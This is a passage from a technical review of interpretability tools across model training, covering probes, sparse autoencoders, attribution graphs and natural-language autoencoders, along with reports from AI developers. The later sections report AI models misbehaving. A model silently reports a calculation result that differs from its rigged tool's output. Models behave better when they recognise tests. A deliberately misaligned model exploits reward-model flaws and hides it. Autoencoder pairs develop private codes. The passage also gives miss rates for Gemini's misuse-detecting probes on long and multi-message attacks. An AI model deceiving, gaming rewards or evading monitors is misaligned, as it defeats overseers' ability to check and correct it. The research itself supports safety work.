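Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, such as code that passes tests. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares probes during such training on code. The probes identify which of several listed tasks belongs to a given entity. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792.

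A monitor that developers never updated would have lost 0.150, about twice as much as one they refitted at each checkpoint. This gap doesn't distinguish rotation from lost information, and the same scores can arise without any rotation.

Suppose a hidden state contains two cues to a yes/no property. Each cue is +1 for yes and −1 for no, plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.24 for the first cue and 1.34 for the second. The best linear probe is right 86.4% of the time. Training then raises the first cue's noise to 3.07 and changes nothing else. The original probe, kept frozen, still gives the first cue more weight, so its accuracy falls to 71.4%. A probe refitted after training relies mainly on the second cue and reaches 79.2%. Both cues still lie along their original directions, so the gap between the two probes comes entirely from how they weight the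 cues.

The paper's evidence is inconsistent on whether the refitted probe's score declines. In one analysis, the score falls fairly steadily (its rank correlation with training step is −0.893). In another analysis of reinforcement learning on code, a refitted probe shows no trend, even though the model's own accuracy with ten pairs drops from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps.

Fine-tuning can also make a property easier for a probe to read. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The model's own errors fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. Two further training stages barely changed either figure.

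### Language models that learn to use images

Developers often build multimodal models by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model and training the combination. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for features that this training had changed in three such models, based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They took public SAEs for the original language models, trained them further on the multimodal models' hidden states, and compared each entry's decoder direction before and after this further training.

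A feature counted as adapted if it was active on inputs with images and its direction was among the quarter that had turned most. About 5% of features met this definition in the Llama-based model, 20% in the Gemma-based one and 13% in the Qwen-based one. These figures can't exceed 25%, and they don't measure how much each model changed, because a quarter of the directions would count as having turned most even if all of them had barely moved.

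Batra and colleagues report that matching the full dictionaries supported comparing entries by index. But as with SAE-Track, some of the rotation may come from the SAE's further training. Directions in early layers rotated further when the SAE's training included image tokens, so the choice of training tokens clearly had an influence. Training the SAE further on the unchanged language model, with more than one seed, would be a useful control here too.

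Rotation did help identify useful features. In PaliGemma 2, the Gemma-based model, the researchers selected features for spatial relations such as "behind" and ablated their directions. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points on spatial questions and by 0.1 points on general questions about images. When they dropped the requirement that features be adapted, the ablations lowered accuracy on general questions by 24 to 26 points.

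An SAE trained from random weights had no index in common with the language model's dictionary. In the Llama-based model, the ten features it ranked highest for spatial questions all came from one early layer and were active on every test example, and ablating them had almost no effect.

Batra and colleagues also tested whether the spatial features mattered before PaliGemma 2's final stage of instruction tuning. They ablated the same ten directions in the earlier version, which could already process images. This lowered accuracy by an average of about 3 points, compared with 12.3 in the final version. Ablating two of the features slightly improved accuracy in the earlier version but lowered it in the final one. The researchers conclude that these two spatial behaviours emerged during multimodal training.

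The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The ten features were chosen because removing them did the most damage in the final model, so removing them should do less damage in any other version. The earlier version may also represent the same relations along different directions. A fairer test would also select the ten features that matter most in the earlier version and ablate both sets in both versions.

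## Attribution compared across inputs and checkpoints

Ablation requires a new run of the model for every feature or group of features tested. Feature attribution is faster, because a few gradient computations estimate the effect of every token or feature at once. But each attribution explains one output of one model on one input. To describe a change, researchers have to compare many attributions, and two scores can differ because of the text, the weights or the settings of the method.

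### The same token with a different score

Integrated gradients, which Bayazit and colleagues used to estimate the effects of their features, compares the real input x with a reference input x′, called the baseline. The score of input j is

scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ on the straight line from x′ to x

where f is the output. The scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Suppose a model represents each token by one number, and its score for the next word "flooded" is the product of the last two numbers. "Bank" is 2, "river" is 3 and "steep" is 1, so the score is 6 after "river bank" and 2 after "steep bank". The derivative of the score with respect to "bank" is the other word's number. Along a straight line from a baseline of zero for both words to their actual values, that derivative averages 1.5 with "river" and 0.5 with "steep". The attribution to "bank" is therefore 2 ×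 1.5 = 3 in the first text and 2 × 0.5 = 1 in the second, although the word and the weights are the same in both.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. Here the other word's baseline stays at zero and only the one for "bank" varies:

| Baseline for "bank" | Score of "bank" after "river" | Score of "bank" after "steep" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 |

The score of "bank" falls, stays the same or rises from "river" to "steep", depending on the row, and nothing in the model determines which row is correct.

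A baseline can go out of date between checkpoints. In the "maison" example, the hidden state is (3, 1) and the readout for "est" is (2, 0), so the French feature scores 6 against a baseline of zero. Suppose training shifts every hidden state by (−2, 0) and adds a constant 4 to the readout to compensate. The output is still 6, but the feature's score drops to 2. If the baseline shifts with the hidden states, the score is 6 again. Recomputing the baseline from the same reference text at every checkpoint is therefore safer than keeping a fixed vector.

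Diffusion language models fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) recompute the baseline at each step and layer by masking the prompt, then compare the resulting hidden states with those from the unmasked prompt. In one hand-picked example, a model had to decide whether "channel" meant the same thing in two sentences. The word "France" counted against its answer in the shallowest layers and in favour of it by the middle layers.

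At any one step and layer, the scores add up to the prompt's total effect there. This doesn't guarantee that scores can be compared between steps. By default, the target is whatever the model has written so far, so a token's score can change because the target changed. A version of the method with a fixed target avoids this.

### Equal scores and opposite behaviour

Two checkpoints can also have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a change in the input. For example, suppose an output depends on one input, which has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output at the first checkpoint rises steadily from 0 to 1. At the second, it rises to 1.5 halfway and then falls to 1. The attribution is 1 at both checkpoints because the output increases by 1 overall. But a small increase in the input from its actual value would raise the output at the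 first checkpoint and lower it at the second.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

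The theorem concerns what the output does when one input moves within a small interval around its real value. It needs two further conditions. The baseline has to lie at least partly outside that interval. The set of possible models also has to be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Then for any score and any local behaviour, some model has both. A test that uses only the score to decide between two local behaviours satisfies

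true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

so it does no better than guessing.

These rates are for the worst case over all possible models, and the methods may do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

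Under the theorem, the scores still add up to the true difference between the input and the baseline, but one token's score does not reliably show what would happen if that token changed a little. To find that out, the researchers recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bayazit and colleagues similarly checked their attributions by ablating features at each checkpoint.

### Texts newer than the training data

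An attribution method can work better on some texts than on others. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attribution methods on BERT, fine-tuned on six datasets of news, fact-checks and reviews. The test texts came from the training period and two later periods, so topics and vocabulary changed while the model stayed fixed.

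To score each method, the researchers removed the tokens it ranked highest, or kept only those tokens, and compared the effect on the prediction with that of random tokens. They expected scores to fall wherever the model's accuracy fell, but in most cases scores rose or fell depending on the method, with no such pattern. Attention multiplied by its gradient was the most dependable method. On Yelp reviews, it scored more than twice the random level in every period. Two other methods generally failed to beat random tokens. If a token's attribution changes between old and new texts, the method may simply have become more or less accurate.

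### Attribution graphs

Scores for tokens don't show the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, map those steps for a single prompt and a single predicted token. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. An attribution graph then links the tokens, the active features and the output:

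edge = strength of the source feature × connection weight on this prompt

The edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation function. The model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions.

The edges add up only because the researchers fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale hidden states between layers at their values for that prompt. They also add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it.

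An edge in an attribution graph can differ between two prompts because an attention head attends differently, but the graph doesn't explain why the attention changed. Suppose a feature for "Sally" has strength 3 and connects to a later feature through an attention head, with a fixed connection strength of 2. If the head gives "Sally" half its attention, the edge is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. If it gives "Sally" a tenth of its attention on another prompt, the edge is 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues give a real example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about "Aunt Sally" and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only that the completion came from the earlier "Sally".

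Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score comes from multiplying the hidden states at two positions, so if each state is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to positions with features for names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers kept these heads from matching the "name of aunt or uncle" features, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

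The extension uses sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and Kamath and colleagues warn that attributions may become very specific to one prompt. It also doesn't automatically show why the other positions got less attention. The research group OpenMOSS instead adds attention features as extra nodes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can now draw such graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

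Long texts are harder to analyse because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the number grows with length. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes but loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. On unusual text, error terms can dominate the graph. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. If such a passage appears halfway through a conversation, a change in the graph may only mean that the transcoder has stopped working well.

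### Merging graphs from different prompts

Some connections between features don't pass through attention, and their weights are the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest such weights link features with no obvious relation, because features share the same space and interfere. These links clutter a general map of the model built from the weights. Favoring connections between features that are active together removes much of the clutter, but the map then depends heavily on which texts the researchers sampled, and it works poorly when one feature suppresses another. The approach worked best for two-digit addition, where the researchers could run all 10,000 problems and keep only the features active on at least ten of them.

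A second obstacle is that different features do the same job on different prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. They usually handle this problem by grouping related features by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to group features based on their descriptions. On questions that require an intermediate fact to identify a capital city, the model found a group for that fact in 97 of 100 prompts. Labeling groups this way makes it practical to compare many graphs, but two groups with the same label may still work differently.

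The pooling rule matters too. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses factual edits to locate knowledge in attribution graphs, combines several phrasings of one fact with a power mean:

pooled score = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

Suppose one feature scores 4 on both of two phrasings, and another scores 9 on the first and 0 on the second. With p = ½, the pooled scores are 4 and 2.25, so the steady feature ranks higher. With p = 2, they are 4 and 6.4, and the order reverses. The method also discards features that move up on some phrasings and down on others, which reduces noise but removes any feature whose role really depends on the wording.

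A model may be doing the same thing on different inputs even when their graphs look different. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on coarser circuits, whose parts are whole attention heads and MLPs. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The tokens came from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a control mixture.

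The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only in one frequency band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The difference in structure came largely from the extraction method, which selects from redundant connections and can select different ones each time. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. The researchers did not test whether individual features or token positions are specialised.

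Changing the sentence pattern may have a larger effect than changing the vocabulary. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for one task activate distinct circuits, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a single circuit for a whole task can mix several mechanisms. Under Makou and colleagues' standard, two circuits with different structures count as different mechanisms only if each also fails on the other's prompts.

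How consistent a circuit looks across inputs also depends on whether it is made of whole components or single neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of a task, but ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on it about as much as ablating an unrelated task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores in GPT-2 vary between inputs even when researchers measure each effect exactly, by intervention, instead of estimating it from gradients, so better measurement won't remove all of this variation.

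### Features that take turns

Between checkpoints, researchers can keep the text fixed and let only the weights vary. Ge and colleagues, whose crosscoders followed features through 32 checkpoints, also asked which of those features matter for subject-verb agreement. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk", the natural baseline is the same sentence with singular and plural swapped. Each feature's score is

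score = (z on the real sentence − z on the swapped one) × ∂m/∂z

where z is the feature's activation and m is the preference for the right verb over the wrong one. They used the integrated version, which averages the gradient between the two sentences.

In Pythia-160M, two features for plural nouns emerged first, one of them specialised in plural subjects. A feature for compound subjects and for phrases such as "near the desk" emerged next, followed by two features that mark where such phrases end. These two features and the one before them alternated as the largest contributor. The model apparently kept changing how it handled agreement after it had begun to get it right.

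The turn-taking could also come from a single feature of the model changing gradually. A crosscoder has one set of activations z for all checkpoints, so the bracketed term in the formula is the same at each checkpoint, and a score can change only if the decoder direction or the later layers change. If a feature of the model gradually changed its firing pattern, the crosscoder would tend to split it into separate features. The two features for phrase endings, one more accurate than the other, could be such a pair.

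Ge and colleagues then ablated the highest-ranked features and, in a separate test, all the others. On agreement and two other tasks, a few tens of features out of 98,304 were enough to break or restore performance throughout training. This is good evidence that the attributions identify features the model uses. But because the ranking averages over all checkpoints, it could miss a feature that mattered only briefly.

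### Heads that swap roles

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with attention heads in an earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They extracted circuits from Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters at many checkpoints. They scored every connection using gradients and kept the smallest set that gave at least 80% of the model's performance.

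The main task was to complete sentences that mention two people, say John and Mary, and then describe John giving something to someone, so that the missing last word is "Mary". "Name-mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. In Pythia-160M, one head began doing this after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, around step 14,000. Late in training, another head stopped helping the model continue sequences such as "11, 12", just as a different head started to. Performance on the tasks stayed steady.

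To see whether the way the model produced its answers had changed, the researchers identified three stages in the finished model's circuit for the name task. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and the last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. For each stage, the researchers measured how much of the effect came from the expected heads. Once the circuit had formed, the shares were stable and generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage.

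These measures come from the finished model, so they show that earlier checkpoints already used its algorithm. They could miss a second algorithm running alongside it. The researchers tracked the algorithm for only this one task, and the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed a good deal even late in training.

The heads included in each circuit also fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Some of that fluctuation may be extraction noise of the kind Makou and colleagues later found. Repeating the extraction at one checkpoint would show how much. The evidence for the role swaps is stronger, because Tigges and colleagues identified them by measuring what each head does.

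### Attributing the change itself

All these studies explain each checkpoint separately and then compare the explanations. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, attribute the change directly. They apply the idea of integrated gradients to the weights, with the weights before each training step as the baseline for the weights after it:

final output = initial output + sum over steps and weights of (change in weight × average gradient)

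The average is over points on the straight line between the old and new weights. Each change in a weight is a sum of contributions from training examples, plus a term for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. This gives a score for every combination of training step, weight and example. The researchers prove that the sum is exact for AdamW, a common optimiser.

How much of a change in output is attributed to each weight depends on the path the weights took during training. Suppose the output is the product of two weights that go from (1, 1) to (2, 3), so it rises from 1 to 6. If the first weight changes before the second, it accounts for 1 of the 5 points and the second accounts for 4. If the second weight changes before the first, the first accounts for 3 points and the second for 2. Someone who saved only the first and last checkpoints and assumed a straight path between them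 would attribute 2 points to the first weight and 3 to the second, which is wrong for both paths even though the total is right.

In tests on three small networks, the sum reproduced every classification when the researchers averaged the gradient over 100 points per step. With ten points, it matched only 75% of a transformer's answers on modular addition. Using the scores to choose which weights to delete from an image classifier worked about as well as an established method that retrains the network after each round of deletion.

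Eichin and colleagues then applied the method to grokking on modular addition. They found that the middle of the network learned a mechanism after memorisation, and that the input embeddings and the last layers aligned with it in a final phase. In the pretraining of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter multilingual model, MLPs in the outer layers dominated at first, and attention in the middle layers gained influence later.

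The main obstacle is the amount of computation and storage required. For a model with a million weights, trained for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples, the full set of scores for one output would contain 10 trillion numbers. Researchers can add up the scores as they go, but the exact result still requires the weights at every step. For large models they have to skip steps, which can distort each weight's share, as in the small example.

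The scores are also for weights and training examples, not for features that a person can name. But the theorem extends to hidden states, and a probe's score is a simple function of those, so researchers could in principle use the theorem to find which training steps and texts taught a model to represent French.

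## Reports from developers who use these tools

Tracing exactly how a feature changes during training requires the weights from every training step, which usually only the model's developer has. Developers also have the training data and real user conversations, but they publish few reports on their own models. These are case reports, close to how people use the tools, but they are hard to check because outsiders can rarely repeat tests that rely on private models and data.

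### Probes that screen prompts to Gemini

Google runs probes on Gemini to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in January 2026, describes tests of these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe reads the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one middle layer and combines them into a single score. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and synthetic conversations with several messages, then tested them on long prompts that placed a request next to whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

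The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and a positive average counts as an attack. With 900,000 tokens of code around the attack, the average is almost exactly −1. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but even if each attack token counts 1,000 times as much as a code token, the weighted average is still negative, at −0.4.

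Taking the highest score of any token avoids this dilution, and the researchers call such designs MultiMax. But a longer prompt also has more chances for a harmless token to score highly. If each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, this affects 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts. A compromise is to compute an attention-weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keep the highest.

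| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several messages missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
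| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as using ten-token windows but was 22 times as expensive. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to search about 2,500 designs. The best probe it found performed about as well as the one with ten-token windows.

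No probe in the table handled conversations well, although the training data included some. A linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.4% of the attacks that developed over several messages, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. The probes may have struggled because the harmful intent emerges from several messages together, so no short window contains it. As with the factuality probe that flipped during conversations, good results on short prompts did not reliably predict performance on later messages.

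Unlike a logistic probe, these more complex probes vary with the random seed used in training. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Selecting the best version lowered test error by a median of only 0.003, while the best design's typical error was 0.039 lower than the averaging probe's. Error margins were wide, and the best designs were statistically indistinguishable.

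Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the hidden states. When the researchers passed only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe and Flash together had a lower measured error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though again with overlapping error margins. The main experiments vary the prompts rather than the weights, so they don't show how long a probe would keep working if Google trained the model further.

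### Turning hidden states into text

Researchers must choose in advance what a probe will detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that writes a description of a hidden state without being given a question. The tool, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a token's vector and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the hidden state from that text alone.

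The researchers judge the pair by the share of variance it explains:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean hidden state)

If hidden states have an average squared distance of 10 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the pair explains 70% of the variance.

A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model writes nonsense, because the model has never received a hidden state as input. The researchers first trained it to produce summaries, written by Claude, of the text leading up to each token. After this training alone, reconstructions from its descriptions explained 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that led to better reconstructions, which raised the figure to 60–80%. The descriptions also became more informative in tests with known answers, although the gains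 were sometimes small.

This training doesn't require each sentence of a description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained invented details, such as a quotation that wasn't in the text. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the input, because researchers can't look up what a model was representing.

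### What Anthropic found with NLAs

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

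This suggested that the training data might contain prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and the researchers later found such data. This independent confirmation is good evidence that an NLA can provide a useful lead.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

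The timing is weaker evidence than the precomputed answer. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but this suspicion didn't appear in the descriptions at neighbouring tokens. Since an NLA can miss something the model is openly writing at nearby tokens, the fact that earlier descriptions don't refer to deception doesn't show that the model wasn't representing it.

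Interventions provide some causal evidence. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number, and it nearly always gave an even one. They edited the NLA's description at one token to describe even numbers as bringing a penalty, then reconstructed hidden states from the original and edited descriptions. Adding the difference between these states to the model's hidden state at that token produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did.

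### Features linked to recognising a test

Developers particularly want to track features that represent that the model is being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does with users. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When its researchers subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests from the model's hidden states, the rate rose to about 8%.

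Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider this a partial fix for a test that had stopped working. The comparison shows that the steering vector affects the final model's behaviour. To find out when the underlying feature formed, researchers would have to compare training checkpoints, and might need to refit the vector at each one. The 8% may also include side effects of the steering.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured, without steering, how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation and had a language model check whether the NLA's descriptions referred to a test. They counted a conversation as recognised if at least one description did. By this measure, the model recognised more than 5% of the conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 its written output never mentioned a test. Anthropic's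 *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the rate at 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary use of the Claude website.

The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in 1,000 refers to a test by mistake, sampling 50 tokens per conversation will wrongly flag about 5% of conversations, and sampling 500 will wrongly flag 39%. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore have to use the same number of tokens from each conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for relative comparisons. As expected, it rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test, fell when they steered it away, and was the same or lower when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic.

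### An audit of single claims

In July 2026, Dingeto, whose work on outdated probes came up earlier, tested how much of an NLA's text its reconstruction score depends on, using a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from the NLA's descriptions, and Dingeto replaced each one with a false alternative, much like changing "a report from Paris" to "a report from Rome". If the reconstruction became clearly worse, it had depended on that claim.

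Dingeto measures reconstruction by cosine similarity, relative to the similarity between mismatched pairs:

score = (cosine − chance) / (1 − chance)

The released NLA scored 0.84, which is the score a model would get if mismatched pairs had an average cosine of 0.5 and correct pairs had 0.92. This score is not on the same scale as Anthropic's 60–80% of variance. Yet the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims, or between 1.6% and 4.2% depending on how large a drop had to be to count.

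The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction responds weakly to single changes. In a control where Dingeto knew that the hidden state encoded a certain topic, a related test detected the topic 28% of the time. If the main audit missed claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7.5%.

Other tests suggest the score mostly reflects the general subject. Paraphrasing the descriptions left it high, but masking their content words made it collapse. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the hidden states only about a third as well as they recovered the subject. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details were absent from those states. But some may have been present in another form, since the model's next-token predictions reflected such details in late layers.

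A change from "Paris" to "Rome" between two descriptions is very weak evidence that the model changed, but a change of subject that repeats at many tokens is stronger evidence.

In small transformers trained on template stories and similar texts, Dingeto found that a verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, in which the verbaliser's description contains a false statement that the reconstructor has learned to interpret. This happened in all five ordinary training runs. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

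Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in Claude's NLAs, because paraphrasing the text or translating it into French barely reduced the variance explained. But if "Paris" had become a code for something else, a French translation would still contain "Paris", so translating the text would not reveal the code. A separately trained reconstructor would be a better test for such codes.

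### Whether an NLA needs retraining with the model

An NLA's verbaliser reads hidden states, so further training of the model can make it outdated in the same way as a probe. Suppose every hidden state moves to h′ = Ah + t. In principle, researchers could undo the movement before the verbaliser reads the state:

description = verbaliser(A⁻¹(h′ − t))

This is reasonable to try given Dingeto's affine realignment of probes, but it wouldn't help with a new feature that the old verbaliser never learned to describe.

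Retraining creates a different problem. Anthropic illustrated it with a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, whose training included invented documents about a University of Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. AI agents then tried to find the cause of this behavior. Anthropic reports that agents unable to search the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one.

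The researchers trained this NLA on general text, without the invented documents, but its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of those documents. A reference to the study could therefore come from the hidden state, the verbaliser's weights, or both. The same ambiguity would arise if researchers started a new NLA from each training checkpoint.

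References to reward models also spiked about halfway through the NLA's training, although the misaligned model was not changing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't explain the spike. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not the reward-model idea behind them. As with dictionaries, comparing checkpoints therefore requires a baseline of several NLAs trained on one checkpoint, at the same layer and for the same number of steps.

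Researchers could also apply Gupte and colleagues' staleness measure to an old NLA and a retrained one. But even an old NLA with no staleness may get details wrong, because the score hardly depends on them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Frequently retraining NLAs would take a lot of compute, since it requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the model. NLAs also generate hundreds of tokens for each description. In May 2026, Anthropic considered them impractical for reading every token of a long conversation or for large-scale monitoring during training.

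Its researchers also work on simpler tools, such as the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts in a hidden state using one linear map per layer, averaged over many token positions. In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. The lens became more reliable when they grouped similar hidden states and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings. So even when a model's weights are fixed, how well such a tool works depends on which parts of a text researchers use to build it.

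In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December why Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. The team now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what happens inside models at different levels of abstraction. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda and colleagues described.

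Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so readers can learn less from its text about how it reached an answer. That makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read hidden states directly. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and it wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.
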